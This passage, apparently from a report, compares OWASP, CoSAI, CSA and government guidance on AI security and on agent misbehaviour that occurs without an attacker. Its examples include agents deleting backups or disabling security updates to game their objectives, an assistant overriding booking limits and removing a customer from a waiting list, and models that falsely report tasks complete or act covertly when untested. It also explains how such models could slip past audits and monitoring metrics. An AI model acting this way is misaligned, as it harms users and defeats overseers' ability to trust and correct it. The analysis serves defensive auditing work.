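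These tests probably detect a wrong goal more reliably than they detect deception. An assistant that has learned to choose early meetings instead of convenient ones has no reason to act differently during a test. But the company still has to guess which pattern the model learned, and it will miss some.

### Rogue actions on CoSAI's map

The dispute over ASI10 doesn't affect CoSAI's Risk Map. Its entry on rogue actions includes accidents, so deleting the backups would belong there either way. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*, the map is a taxonomy of risks across an AI system's whole life and underlies all four of the coalition's workstreams.

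The map is related to Google's earlier *SAIF Risk Map*, which also ends its list with rogue actions. The Coalition for Secure AI announced on 16 September 2025 that Google had donated the data from its Secure AI Framework. For each risk, Google marks where in the development process people or systems can introduce it and where somebody can recognise it. This layout would suit goal misgeneralization, since trainers introduce a wrong goal long before an operator sees its effects.

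Google doesn't use the layout for that purpose in its list. Two of its 15 risks are named for training data, one covering poisoned data and the other data that the developer had no authority to use. None is named for the training objective or for a mismatch between that objective and what the model learned. A company can therefore classify the deleted backups as a rogue action, but an investigator trying to trace the deletion back to training would have no entry to follow.

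A catalogue of controls such as CSA's AICM could fill this gap, because it assigns duties to model providers as well as to their customers. A control could require a provider to show that it had tested a model in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions. Such a control would fit naturally in CSA's planned Catastrophic Risk Annex.

### Companies that did not train the model

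The consortia have good reason to say little about training, since most companies that use their guidance rent their models. OWASP says its taxonomy of agent threats is for people who build and defend agentic applications, such as developers, architects, quality engineers and security professionals. Most of them cannot redesign a model's rewards, but they can quickly remove an agent's permission to delete backups.

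The reply is weaker for reward hacking, because the company that deploys an agent often sets the objective and can correct it, even if it may be unable to correct the goals the model learned in training. In the backup example, whoever assigned the task, not the provider, decided that cost was all that mattered. That person could have told the agent to cut costs while keeping every backup from the past year, and could have judged it on its success in restoring lost data as well as on the bill.

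The reply also doesn't justify how little the guidance says about testing for wrong goals. Buyers can run trials like the one with the afternoon calendars and ask a provider how widely it varied its training tasks. The CoSAI sponsors that train large models could also act on advice about training, even if most readers of CoSAI's papers could not.

### The governments' guidance of May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint guidance on AI agents from government agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, it was published on 1 May 2026. It covers both threats to agents and risks that arise from the agents' own behaviour.

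The agencies' main example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a reboot. They call this specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. They also treat over-optimisation, misread instructions and deception as behavioural risks, and discuss manipulation by attackers separately. But they use "rogue agents" only for compromised agents, which is a narrower meaning than the term has in OWASP's ASI10.

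They also say who should act on each part of the advice. The section for developers and vendors covers training. It recommends using reward modelling, which usually means training a separate model to score an agent's behaviour, and adversarial testing to detect specification gaming. It also tells developers to include security constraints alongside performance goals.

In a simple version of the uptime example, an agent earns one point for every hour a server runs in a 30-day month, and installing the monthly update takes an hour.

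| | Updates installed | Updates disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Points for uptime only | 719 | 720 |
| With 50 points off for a missed update | 719 | 670 |

An agent that earns points only for uptime scores higher if it disables updates than if it leaves them on. With the penalty, disabling updates scores lower, so the agent no longer gains by leaving the server exposed.

This works against reward hacking, but it doesn't help when the feedback was already right. Suppose the agent trained only on servers that were quiet at night, and its trainers rightly rewarded it for rebooting them then. It might learn to reboot servers at night rather than when few people need them, which would disrupt a hospital's emergency department. The agencies' advice on evaluation is more relevant to this case, and of all the guidance discussed here it comes closest to moving the coin. The agencies want developers to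 test agents on unusual cases beyond typical training conditions, and to vary the tools, the timing and the presence of other agents.

The agencies recommend that operators compare an agent's active objectives with "approved baseline specifications" before it acts. Because people have approved the specification, past mistakes cannot become the standard. But the check compares one statement of a goal with another, so the night-time reboots would pass it. The agencies also recommend looking for discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour. This would catch the hospital agent only if it described its aim as avoiding busy hours.

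The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend threat modelling, for which they refer readers to OWASP's list of risks, and System Theoretic Process Analysis, which does not need an adversary. Analysts use the second method to find harm that arises from how people, software and equipment interact, even when no single part is faulty. The agencies want organisations to use it for safety and security together.

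Until evaluation methods mature, they tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also recommend limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Even a low-risk task can turn out badly for someone. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited this as an example of the goal misalignment described in the May guidance. The gym's software could have prevented both changes by enforcing the booking period itself and letting the assistant alter only its own user's bookings.

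## False and harmful outputs

The gym's software could have refused the assistant's changes, but a booking rule can't stop an assistant from giving a wrong answer. Even a system with no tools can do harm through its output. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might say that two medicines are safe to take together when they are not. It might insult a customer, or accurately explain how to make an illegal drug from cold tablets. Its reply might also contain code that the customer's browser then runs.

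Each of these problems needs a different check. Somebody has to know about medicines to catch the false answer. The insult is recognisable from the text, but whether the explanation about cold tablets is harmful depends on who is asking and why. The code is harmless in a plain-text email but dangerous on a web page, so the check depends on where the reply is going.

| Problem | What a checker needs to know | OWASP entry |
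|---|---|---|
| The output is false | The facts | Overreliance, later Misinformation (LLM09:2025, LLM07:2026) |
| The output is harmful to read or use | The reader and the likely use | None of its own |
| Other software executes the output | The program that receives it | Improper Output Handling (LLM05:2025, LLM10:2026) |

### From overreliance to misinformation

OWASP's 2023 list covered false output under the name Overreliance, which describes a mistake by the person who believes the model. The entry became Misinformation in the 2025 edition, as Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* focuses instead on the model's output, defining the risk as false or misleading information that appears credible. It still treats overreliance as a related issue that makes the damage worse.

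One of OWASP's examples shows why the name matters. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, although another page of the airline's website said he could not. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay. It found that he had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another, whereas the old name suggests that he should have checked.

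OWASP names hallucination as a major cause of false outputs. The model fills gaps in its training data with statistically likely text, which can sound right but have no basis. Biased training data and incomplete information also contribute. None of these causes involves an attacker or requires the model to have learned a wrong goal. However, a model will guess more often if its training rewarded confident guesses over admitting ignorance, a cause OWASP does not list.

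Some misleading answers are hard to catch by checking facts one at a time. OWASP cites health chatbots that suggested experts were still debating treatments that had no support. Each sentence in such an answer might be defensible, since someone does disagree, but the reader is still misled.

The 2025 entry recommends eight controls. The first is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application fetches documents from a trusted source and gives them to the model with the question. Air Canada's chatbot could have received the current bereavement policy this way. The model may still get the policy wrong, and it will repeat any error in an outdated document. The fetched text also enters the context window, so a company that uses a public wiki to reduce false answers gives attackers another place to hide instructions.

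OWASP also recommends fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. This is one of the few places where the LLM Top 10 advises changing the model itself, and many companies that rent a model can fine-tune it. OWASP further recommends validating important outputs automatically and, for code, following secure coding practices.

The other four controls depend on the user. OWASP wants companies to encourage users to check answers against outside sources, explain the risks to them, label AI-generated content clearly and train people in critical thinking. The advice therefore still covers overreliance, which used to have its own entry. These measures help a lawyer who can look up a cited case more than a patient who is using a medical chatbot because no doctor is available.

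In one of OWASP's two scenarios, attackers find out which software packages coding assistants tend to invent, then publish malicious packages under those names. Developers who follow the assistant's suggestion install the attackers' code. The model makes the error unaided, and the attacker exploits it. A tool that checks only whether a package exists will catch the invented name until an attacker registers it, but a list of packages that the company has approved would still work afterwards.

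In the other scenario, a company's medical chatbot harms patients because it is not accurate enough. OWASP states that the breakdown "did not require a malicious attacker", one of the most direct acknowledgements in the LLM Top 10 that harm can occur without an attack.

### Wrong answers that trigger actions

OWASP widened its definition of misinformation in the 2026 edition. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it now includes incorrect, incomplete or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. OWASP also lists ambiguous prompts among the causes. Teaching users to be sceptical does not help when a program accepts the output without checking it.

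Misinformation ranked low in the practitioners' vote but high in the incident records, the widest such gap on the 2026 list, according to Invicti. It rose only two places, from ninth to seventh, because the incident data counted for just a quarter of the score. OWASP's explanation, quoted by Invicti, is that people and software now act on a model's confident claims, so "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action" more often than the voters assumed.

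Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reviews a company's code and reports anything that looks broken. If the assistant invents a critical vulnerability, an engineer may spend three hours looking for a flaw that does not exist. An assistant that could also change the production system might try to fix the imaginary flaw and break something that worked.

Errors also accumulate over a long task. If an agent works through 20 steps, each relying on the one before, and has an independent 98% chance of getting each step right, it completes the task without a mistake in 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of cases. A person who reads the answer at every step can notice a mistake before the next step relies on it, but when the agent carries on automatically, people may not have a chance to notice until the end.

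This makes OWASP's explanation plausible, but a high incident count does not establish it. Establishing it would require data on how often false outputs triggered automated steps and how often people read and believed them. OWASP cites the Air Canada case and the fake legal cases from ChatGPT, and in both, people believed the false output. Such cases may be overrepresented in public records because journalists like to write about them and courts publish their decisions. Advait Patel, who created the security tool OWASP DockSec, gave ReversingLabs a simpler reason for differences between the two measures. He said the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflects what has caused harm.

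*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Mend.io, goes further, arguing that voters think mainly about attackers while the record shows that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The high rank voters gave prompt injection fits the claim about their thinking. But the claim about expense does not follow from a count of incidents, which does not measure what each one cost. Failures labelled "misinformation" can also involve an attacker, as the invented packages show.

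For 2026, OWASP recommends grounding outputs in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. In Infosecurity Magazine's summary, the language model does the verifying. That may catch a one-off error, but a model that treats an invented package as real may well confirm it when asked again. Pete Pickerill of Liquibase told ReversingLabs that verification has to happen outside the model for any agent working on production systems. Mend.io, which sells such checks, says the checker should not come from the same model family as the model it checks.

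What the check measures matters as much as who performs it. Suppose a coding assistant proposes a fix for a security flaw, and the team tests it by repeating the original attack. The team accepts the fix because the attack now fails, but a slightly different attack would still succeed. Mend.io therefore advises teams to test whether the vulnerable path still exists in the code.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, also advises against systems in which a model's response triggers payments, emails or configuration changes without checks. It wants a qualified person or a trusted source, such as a database, to confirm any answer that affects safety, money, security or somebody's legal position. For instance, before an airline's chatbot promises a discount, the booking system could check whether the fare rules allow it.

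### Output that other software executes

A programming tutor based on a language model might explain how to add a script to a web page and include a short example. If the website inserts the reply directly into its page, the browser may run the example instead of displaying it. The fault is in how the website handles the reply, since the reply is correct and helpful and nobody has attacked the site.

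OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's outputs before they reach other components. OWASP distinguishes this problem from overreliance, which concerns whether the output is accurate and appropriate. Improper handling interests attackers, according to OWASP, because anyone who can steer the model's output with a prompt gains indirect access to whatever program receives it.

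The main remedy is to treat the model like any other user and check what it sends. OWASP recommends encoding the output to suit its destination. On a web page, for example, the site should encode characters that the browser would read as commands, so that the browser displays them instead. OWASP also recommends parameterized queries for databases, a browser policy that restricts which scripts a page may run, and logging.

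These controls are a form of input validation, because the model's output is the next program's input. They are much more reliable than filters that look for prompt injection, because a browser follows a published grammar and a developer can know exactly which characters it treats as commands. Encoding also works the same way whether an attacker planted the script or the tutor wrote it as an example.

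However, a correctly formatted command can still be harmful. In another of OWASP's scenarios, a chat feature turns users' requests into database commands, and a user asks it to delete every table. A parameterized query does not help, because the model writes the command itself. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers not to execute such commands directly and to use strict query builders, which assemble commands from a limited set of permitted parts. Database permissions that forbid deletion would also work, which makes this a problem of excessive agency too.

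In OWASP's first scenario, which requires no attacker, a general-purpose model passes its reply unchecked to an extension that also has administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance.

The 2026 edition extends the entry to two more destinations, according to Invicti. The first is the text terminal that programmers use, where certain character sequences control the screen. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, says these sequences can clear the screen, move the cursor and create fake prompts, and in some terminals can run code. The second is any program that automatically loads the links in a reply. If an attacker gets the model to include an image whose web address contains the user's private data, the program sends that data to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image.

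Although its scope grew, the entry fell to last place. Patel told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it became more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". A team with limited time might reasonably start with this one anyway, because few other entries have remedies this well understood.

### Harmful content as a by-product of attacks

None of the ten entries in either edition is about content that is harmful to read or use, which OWASP mentions mostly as a result of other risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the 2026 edition prompt injection can lead to "bias or other harmful content". According to the 2025 edition, tampering with training data can introduce biases. Sotiropoulos, summarising that edition in slides that NIST hosts, adds that weaknesses in how an application stores and retrieves documents can allow harmful content to be injected.

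In these descriptions, harmful content comes from an attack or from a flaw that lets bad material in. But a model can also learn slurs and stereotypes from text that nobody tampered with. If the pharmacy's chatbot insults a customer who asked a polite question, the security team could look for an injection, find none, and have no entry to record the case under.

The misinformation category covers only some harmful outputs. If an assistant says a dangerous mixture of cleaning products is safe, its advice is both false and harmful, so it belongs in this category. Accurate instructions for making a poisonous gas are also harmful, but they are not misinformation. A recruitment assistant that ranks some applicants below equally qualified ones because of their names is harder to classify. OWASP lists biased data as a cause of misinformation, so a team could argue that the ranking is false. But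 the harm is unfair treatment, and checking the facts in each applicant's summary would not reveal it.

The move to agents may draw security teams' attention further from false and harmful outputs. In OWASP's announcement of the new list, Rick Caccia, the founder of WitnessAI, said that agents shift security teams' concern from what a model says to what a system does. That priority makes sense for an agent that moves money, but many deployed systems still mainly talk to people, and most of their risk comes from what the model says.

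Not all security bodies draw the line where OWASP does. FS-ISAC, a group through which financial firms share threat information, gives toxicity, biases and ethics their own headings alongside prompt injection and excessive agency in its *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024).

### CoSAI's exclusion of content safety

CoSAI's founding charter (2024) explicitly excludes from the coalition's scope "misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, malware generation, phishing content generation" and "other topics in the domain of content safety". THE Journal's *Industry Group Tackles AI Safety and Security* (2024) called the exclusion interesting. CoSAI's 2026 paper on agents' identities still placed safety and hallucinations out of scope.

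The charter does cover prompt injection, so a hidden instruction that an attacker uses to make a chatbot abusive is in scope, but a chatbot that becomes abusive on its own is not. Preventing a model from writing malware is also out of scope, although one of CoSAI's original workstreams was to prepare defenders for the offensive abilities of AI models.

A division of labour makes sense. The charter says that CoSAI wants to avoid duplicating the work of other organisations, including the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum. The work also requires different skills. An engineer can establish whether a script ran, but deciding whether a joke is hateful takes knowledge of the language, the audience and often the local law. Competing companies can also agree on how to sign a model file even if they disagree about what counts as hateful.

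Content rules are also politically contentious. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes an attendee of an industry meeting on the subject, who feared that combining content moderation with less political problems, such as preventing bioweapons, could lead conservatives to dismiss the whole field as "woke AI". The remark was not about CoSAI, but CoSAI has reason to share the worry because it needs many companies and governments to adopt its guidance.

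The Tech Coalition's *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* argues that companies should put child safety, especially online child sexual exploitation and abuse, in the same risk map as malware and fraud. It points out that a companion chatbot with persistent memory poses very different risks from one that forgets each conversation. Security engineers also review the decision to add memory, because an attacker can plant false information in it. If they review it only for attacks, they may approve a feature that lets a lonely teenager's conversations grow steadily more harmful.

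CoSAI has less reason to exclude hallucinations than hateful content. In 2024, a hallucination was usually just a false sentence that somebody read. CoSAI now writes guidance for agents, and its sample rule for the invoice agent would block a payment to a hallucinated supplier. CoSAI therefore limits some effects of hallucination but leaves the cause to others. Hateful content does its harm when somebody reads it, so there is no later action for a rule to block.

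That is also why the measures that work best elsewhere in these frameworks do little when a model produces harmful content without an attacker. An input filter finds no hostile instruction in a polite question, and taking away the chatbot's tools does not make its replies less abusive. The provider can train the model to behave better, and the company that deploys it can add a classifier that screens replies, have people review material before publication, or narrow what the chatbot may discuss. The pharmacy could limit its chatbot to opening hours and stock and pass every medical question to a pharmacist, which would also prevent most of the dangerous false answers.

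### What an output filter has to catch

Companies that want an auditable version of this advice can turn to CSA. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition of the LLM Top 10 has an appendix that maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks, including AICM. An assessor can use it to go from Misinformation or Improper Output Handling to the AICM controls that OWASP considers relevant. CSA had already matched its own advice to the 2025 list, as Rempe (2025) describes in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*. Both mappings start from OWASP's ten risks, which gives companies no starting point for abusive or biased content, so they would have to search AICM directly for relevant controls.

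"Output filtering" is also too broad a term for an assessor to accept without asking what the filter does. A company could truthfully say it filters every reply when it only encodes characters for the browser. The assessor could test the filter with three sample replies: one containing a script, one politely stating a refund rule the company never adopted, and one insulting the customer. Encoding would make the script harmless but leave the other two replies unchanged. A toxicity classifier would probably stop the insult but not the false refund rule.

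## What the controls and tests require of an organisation

A recruitment assistant that ranks some applicants lower because of their names does not clearly fit any of OWASP's ten risks, but CSA's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) covers it. Control GRC-11 requires an organisation to evaluate its AI systems, models and data regularly for bias and fairness. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) lists the evidence an auditor should ask for: a documented method, training data that reflect the relevant groups, fairness goals built into training, validated measuring tools and regular reports of the findings. Throughout AICM, a control states what the organisation must do, and the guidelines list what an auditor should check. For most other kinds of misbehaviour, however, the evidence reveals much less about the model.

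### How AICM is organised

*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 controls in 18 domains. AICM includes CSA's older Cloud Controls Matrix, so a company that already follows that matrix can extend it to AI without starting again. Because AICM includes these cloud controls, many of its controls have little to do with how a model behaves. Fourteen cover laptops, servers and other endpoint devices, while the Model Security domain has 13.

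Even the Model Security domain is mostly about protecting the model. Eight of its controls guard the model or its training against attack and tampering, three deal with documentation, and two deal with performance and failure. Bregkou lists five risks that persist across companies: model manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of sensitive data, supply chain disruption and the rapid discovery of software flaws. Some of these can happen by accident, but the list does not include a model that learned the wrong goal.

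In version 1.1, CSA added four controls and aligned the wording with the current cloud catalogue. It also updated the questionnaire, which now has 320 questions, and mapped the controls to five other frameworks. Virtualization Review considers the assessment and audit materials more important than the extra controls. That seems right, because some controls are so short that an assessor could do little with them alone. The full text of AIS-11, for example, is "Establish security boundaries for agents."

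Bregkou reports that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, fully matches 145 of AICM's controls, while NIST's AI risk framework and its companion on generative AI match only 18. These figures show where AICM goes further than the other documents, but not what those documents require that AICM lacks. A company therefore cannot use them to check whether AICM would satisfy, say, the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight.

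A low figure may also reflect a sensible division of labour between standards. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, has no equivalent for 104 of AICM's controls. Bregkou explains that 97 of these cover matters such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards.

### Who has to prove what

CSA divides the duties among cloud providers, model providers, application providers, AI customers and "orchestrated service providers", which run the layer between models and applications. The same control can require different evidence from each.

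A&A-01, for example, requires policies and procedures for audits. A model provider has to show that its policies cover retraining, automatic model updates and outside machine-learning software. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* directs auditors to look for audit steps in an application provider's development process, such as security scans before release. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) requires a customer to show that its contracts and purchasing policies include audit requirements for vendors.

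With so many parties involved, a duty can be left to no one. Suppose a bank's chatbot runs on a rented model. The model provider watches average performance across all its customers, the application vendor watches whether the service is running, and the bank watches complaints. Nobody checks whether the answers about mortgages are correct. Control STA-05 has each organisation record which controls it owns, which it inherits from a supplier and which belong to its customer. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines give unclear responsibility for monitoring the model as an example of a gap this record should resolve.

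A company can also take on new duties by changing a model. CSA's definition of a model provider includes organisations that develop and distribute fine-tuned models. A software firm that fine-tunes a rented model and sells the result would therefore have to answer questions about training that an ordinary customer would not.

### Self-assessment and certification

The AI-CAIQ questionnaire turns the controls into questions that a company or an outside assessor can answer. Companies also use it to join STAR for AI, CSA's assurance programme. For Level 1, according to Bregkou, a company submits its self-assessment to the STAR Registry. Level 2 requires certification through a third-party audit.

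A self-assessment is cheap and lets a buyer compare vendors, but it misses any fault the vendor has not noticed. An outside auditor can ask for evidence and find controls that are documented but not in use. Both levels assess the organisation's controls, so a company could earn Level 2 without anyone having measured how often its model misleads people.

The Cloud Security Alliance does not want customers to rely entirely on such certificates. Its customer guidelines call for independent assessments at least once a year, covering the customer's own configuration and use of AI as well as the provider's audits.

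### The controls that concern behaviour

At least 13 of the 247 controls apply directly to what a model takes in, produces or does. None of them mentions a model's goals, honesty or deception. The table shows how each could help if a model misbehaved without an attacker causing it.

| Control | What it requires | If the model deceives or has a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| AIS-09, Input Validation | Check, change or block inputs | Has no hostile input to find |
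| AIS-15, Prompt Differentiation | Help the model tell instructions from data | Does not correct what the model learned to pursue |
| AIS-10, Output Validation | Check, change or block outputs | Catches outputs that are recognisably bad |
| TVM-13, Guardrails | Apply guardrails and keep evaluating them | Depends on what the guardrails check |
| AIS-11, AIS-13 and IAM-18 | Set boundaries for agents, isolate tools and limit access to them | Limit the damage |
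| GRC-15, Human Supervision | Keep people able to oversee and control the system | Helps if they have independent information |
| LOG-15 and LOG-16 | Record and monitor inputs and outputs | Provide material for an investigation |
| MDS-10, Model Continuous Monitoring | Watch performance for sudden or unexpected changes | May stay silent if the goal was wrong from the start |
| MDS-11, Model Failure | Assess and reduce the risk of failure | Helps little, since the evidence is mainly about backups |
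| GRC-11, Bias and Fairness Assessment | Evaluate bias regularly | Finds unfair results of the kinds measured |

A company could meet the other 234 controls, nearly 95% of the catalogue, without meeting any of these. A buyer worried about a model's behaviour should therefore ask about individual controls rather than a total score.

The wording of a control can also be broader than the evidence required for it. AIS-09 covers "adversarial patterns, failure patterns and unwanted behaviour", and a failure pattern need not involve an attacker. For instance, a support assistant might lose track of its rules during a long but ordinary conversation. Yet every threat that the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines name for this control is an adversarial input, such as a manipulated prompt or an attack hidden in an image. A provider could therefore produce all the required evidence after testing thousands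 of adversarial inputs but no long, ordinary conversations.

MDS-11 has a similar problem. Its title suggests a check for models that do the wrong thing, and one audit step is to check whether the design accounts for possible failure modes. The other steps mostly concern redundancy, such as keeping several versions of a model available and making sure that backups work. If a scheduling assistant had learned to book meetings too early, a second copy would keep the service running but make the same mistake.

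CSA's guidance on incidents is more useful here. Under SEF-07, its examples of what a provider's incident categories might consider include model failure, agent misbehaviour, bias and model drift. The response plan would then cover an agent that deleted a company's backups, even if nobody had attacked the agent. For SEF-09, auditors check whether the provider reviews its incident records for patterns such as repeated hallucinations or gradual changes in behaviour. A provider can do this without first deciding what caused each case.

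### Following excessive agency to the evidence

An auditor who starts from OWASP's entry on excessive agency will soon reach IAM-18, which restricts agents to the tools they need for the task. This is also OWASP's main remedy for the email assistant. The obvious test is to log in with the assistant's credential and try to send a message.

The published audit steps for model providers contain no such test. Under IAM-18, the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines list checks on users' consent to training, on whether a model has memorised information about people whose access has ended, and on removing those people's records when the provider retrains it. These are reasonable privacy checks, but they don't concern an agent's tools. The mismatch looks like an editing error, as does one under MDS-13, where the steps for model providers describe the duties of an orchestrated service provider. An auditor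 who follows the IAM-18 steps without rereading the control could approve an assistant with far too much power.

AIS-11, the short control on agents' boundaries, has guidelines that match its subject. A model provider has to show how its model refuses unsafe requests, what limits on agentic use it has documented, and how it detects unusual patterns of use. From a customer, the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines require:

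- a policy on the use of agents that staff know about;
- training on what agents can do and where they fail;
- approval of each agent tool on the basis of a documented risk assessment;
- monitoring for policy violations and unexpected behaviour;
- documentation from vendors about agentic features and the controls on them.

The company with the email assistant could produce all five and still have approved an assistant that can send mail. An auditor who reads the risk assessment and asks why a summarising tool needs to send messages will probably find the fault, but one who checks only that the assessment exists and is signed will miss it.

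CSA tells auditors to use professional judgement and adapt its procedures to current practice, so a good auditor may go well beyond what is listed. But this discretion also means that two auditors could examine the same assistant and reach opposite conclusions.

### Could a model with the wrong goal pass?

MDS-10 is the control most likely to reveal that a model has learned the wrong goal, because it covers the model's performance over time. It requires monitoring that can identify "sudden shifts or unexpected changes in predictions". According to the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, an auditor should look for suitable metrics, a baseline and acceptable limits for each, anomaly detection, regular reports, alerts, and a procedure for investigating a decline in performance.

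Suppose the provider of the scheduling assistant measures how often people accept the times it proposes. In 98% of cases the assistant works for an office that likes early meetings, and people accept 94% of its proposals. In the other 2% it works for an office that prefers afternoons, and people accept only 20%. The overall acceptance rate is 0.98 × 94% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 92.5%.

The provider records 92.5% as the baseline and sets an alert for any fall of more than three percentage points. The rate barely moves from month to month. The provider can honestly show the auditor everything on the list, even though the assistant has the wrong goal.

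If the afternoon offices' share grew to 10%, the overall rate would fall to about 86.6% and set off the alert, but only because the mix of customers had changed. An afternoon office that measured its own acceptance rate would have seen the problem in the first week.

A deceptive model could pass even more easily if the metric relied on the model's own reports. If a provider measures a coding assistant by the number of tasks it reports as complete, the assistant will score well even if those reports are false. CSA requires "appropriate" metrics but doesn't specify where the data should come from, so the auditor has to ask the provider.

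### OWASP's output checks and run-time enforcement

OWASP also has a more technical set of requirements, the AI Security Verification Standard. Its chapter on model behaviour, available in Japanese translation as *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, begins with output format. An application should check every output against a strict schema, which specifies the fields and the type of value each may contain, and reject any that does not fit. It should also cut off outputs that run too long, and programs that receive the output should treat it as untrusted.

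A tester can check these requirements in minutes. If the invoice agent must produce a supplier number, an amount and a date, the tester can feed in a reply without an amount and see whether the application rejects it. But a format check won't catch an invoice for 480 that the agent reads as 4,800, or a payment that serves the wrong goal, because both have the right format.

For hallucination, the chapter requires methods of estimating how reliable or uncertain an output is. These estimates can help when a model is guessing. They are less useful when it has learned the wrong goal, because the scheduling assistant may still give a high confidence estimate that eight o'clock is free.

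The Agent Control Standard is meant to enforce rules while an agent is running. OWASP presents it as a complement to its work on risks, identity, governance and testing. Rick Caccia of WitnessAI called it an important step towards the guidance that security teams need, though his company is a new sponsor of the project.

Enforcement at run time could give an auditor better evidence than a policy document. If a company says its agent cannot email outsiders, the auditor can have the agent attempt it and check whether the system blocks the message. This test would not detect an agent that sends a false report to a permitted colleague, because the rule allows that message.

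OWASP has also released a Framework Crosswalk, which links its guidance to established security and compliance frameworks. This should make it easier to find the control for a listed risk. The crosswalk doesn't strengthen the evidence for that control, so a company that uses it to match the excessive agency risk to control IAM-18 will still need to test the assistant's credential.

### Where AICM deals with alignment

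The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) asks most directly for evidence of alignment under AIS-13, its control on sandboxing. The control requires only that organisations run AI tools and plugins in isolated environments, but in the guidelines for model providers, CSA tells auditors to evaluate a provider's alignment techniques, its "alignment testing processes" and how it improves alignment after an incident.

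This shows that CSA thinks an auditor can examine alignment. But it is easy to miss in a long list about containers, network access and memory limits. CSA also does not specify which behaviours the provider should test for or how much misbehaviour is acceptable.

The anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI was more exact, because it defined covert actions and measured how often each model took them. A provider could show an auditor an alignment testing process for o3 from before or after its anti-scheming training. The AIS-13 guidelines would not require the auditor to reject the earlier version, which took covert actions about 30 times as often.

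Developers' assessments can also be unreliable, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test and a developer has an interest in a good result for its own model. An outside auditor could check whether the tests resemble real work and whether the developer has reported unfavourable results. Existing AICM controls would also help to check whether the model on sale is the one the developer tested. MDS-08 requires comparing cryptographic checksums, which reveal changes to a model's files, and MDS-09 requires digital signatures.

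CSA could ask more of providers by adding an honesty control modelled on GRC-11, which already requires them to show that they built fairness goals into training, measured bias with validated tools and reported the results. The new control could require providers to define covert behaviour, cover it in training, test for it in unfamiliar situations and publish how often it occurs. This would not guarantee an honest model, but a buyer could compare two providers' figures and ask how they obtained them.

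Another approach is a safety case, a form of argument that engineers use in fields such as nuclear power. It starts with a specific safety claim and gives evidence for each step. The company using the invoice agent could claim, for instance, that the agent's errors will never cost more than 20,000 in a day. A daily limit in the payment service would support that claim whatever the model had learned, and an engineer could test the limit.

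To claim that the agent will report every invoice honestly, the company would need evidence about the model itself. It could get some by comparing the agent's reports with the invoices. To argue that the agent would stay honest in situations the company had not tried, it would also need to know how the provider had trained and tested the model.

### What a deploying company can do itself

Most companies that use AI can test permissions and results without seeing how a provider trained the model. The table separates those tests from the evidence that must come from the provider.

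| Question | What the deploying company can do | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent exceed its job? | Use the agent's credential to attempt forbidden actions | Evidence of how often the model attempts such actions |
| Did the model learn the intended goal? | Try cases where the intended goal and likely substitutes lead to different results | The range of situations and rewards in training |
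| Does it report honestly? | Compare its reports with independent records | Rates of covert behaviour in the provider's tests |
| Does it treat people fairly? | Compare its results for similar applicants | Details of training data and fairness goals |
| Has the model changed? | Repeat earlier tests after each update | Notice of the update and a record of what changed |

CSA's guidelines for customers allow for such tests. Under AIS-02, auditors should confirm that a customer's AI applications "behave as intended under secure conditions". CSA's examples, such as input checks and safe error messages, concern conventional software, but a customer could also present results from testing the scheduling assistant on people who prefer afternoons. Under AIS-04, the auditor asks whether the customer has a process for reviewing changes, such as a new model version, and can go back to the old version.

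Contracts can give a company some of the information it cannot observe itself. STA-11 requires service agreements to cover change management, incident communication and the right to audit. A small firm may struggle to get a large provider to accept an audit of how it trains its models, but the firm could still ask for notice of updates and the results of the provider's own tests.

Rare misbehaviour is the hardest thing for a customer to rule out. If an assistant makes no mistake in 300 independent trials, the customer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, because an assistant with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate of 0.4%, which is how often o3 still acted covertly after the anti-scheming training, the customer would need about 750 clean trials. Those trials would have to resemble the customer's real work closely enough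 that the model behaved as it normally would. Designing hundreds of realistic opportunities for an agent to deceive someone is a research project, whereas a customer could run a few dozen trials of a scheduling assistant in an afternoon.

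## The 2026 agent incidents as a test of the frameworks

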